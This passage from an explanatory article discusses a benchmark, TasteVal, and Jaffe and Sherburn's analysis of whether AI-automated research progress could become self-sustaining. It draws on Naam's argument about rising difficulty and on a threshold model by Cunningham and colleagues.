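A more basic obstacle is that the eight tasks stay the same, so TasteVal shows how quickly the designers are improving, whereas Naam's argument is about how quickly the next improvement gets harder. Measuring that would require records of how much effort successive advances in the field took after earlier researchers had used up the easier ideas. The models' progress also came from laboratories with growing budgets and many human researchers, so the trend doesn't show what AI could do alone.

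The kind of research matters too. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions submitted by models, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either, so the models did not trail the experts in novelty on tasks this short. Progress could still slow if the remaining improvements depend on new ideas. Real research also often lacks a scoring function. When four of the tasks were given without one, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by roughly half, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

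Jaffe and Sherburn cite a 2026 model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself only if each additional point on a general capability index raises effective research effort by about 17%. This threshold, like the exponent in Naam's model, compares the growth of research ability with the growth of difficulty. From AI's reported effects on research, Cunningham and colleagues estimated an increase of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold but leaves out the benefit of choosing better experiments. If TasteVal's recent trend held in real laboratories, that benefit would make each unit of experimental computation about 16% more productive per point.

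With both effects included, Jaffe and Sherburn find that progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible assumptions, but only if AI directed every experiment and laboratories spent no research money on people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only if researcher quality mattered a great deal and experiments took up no more than about 30% of the budget. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.
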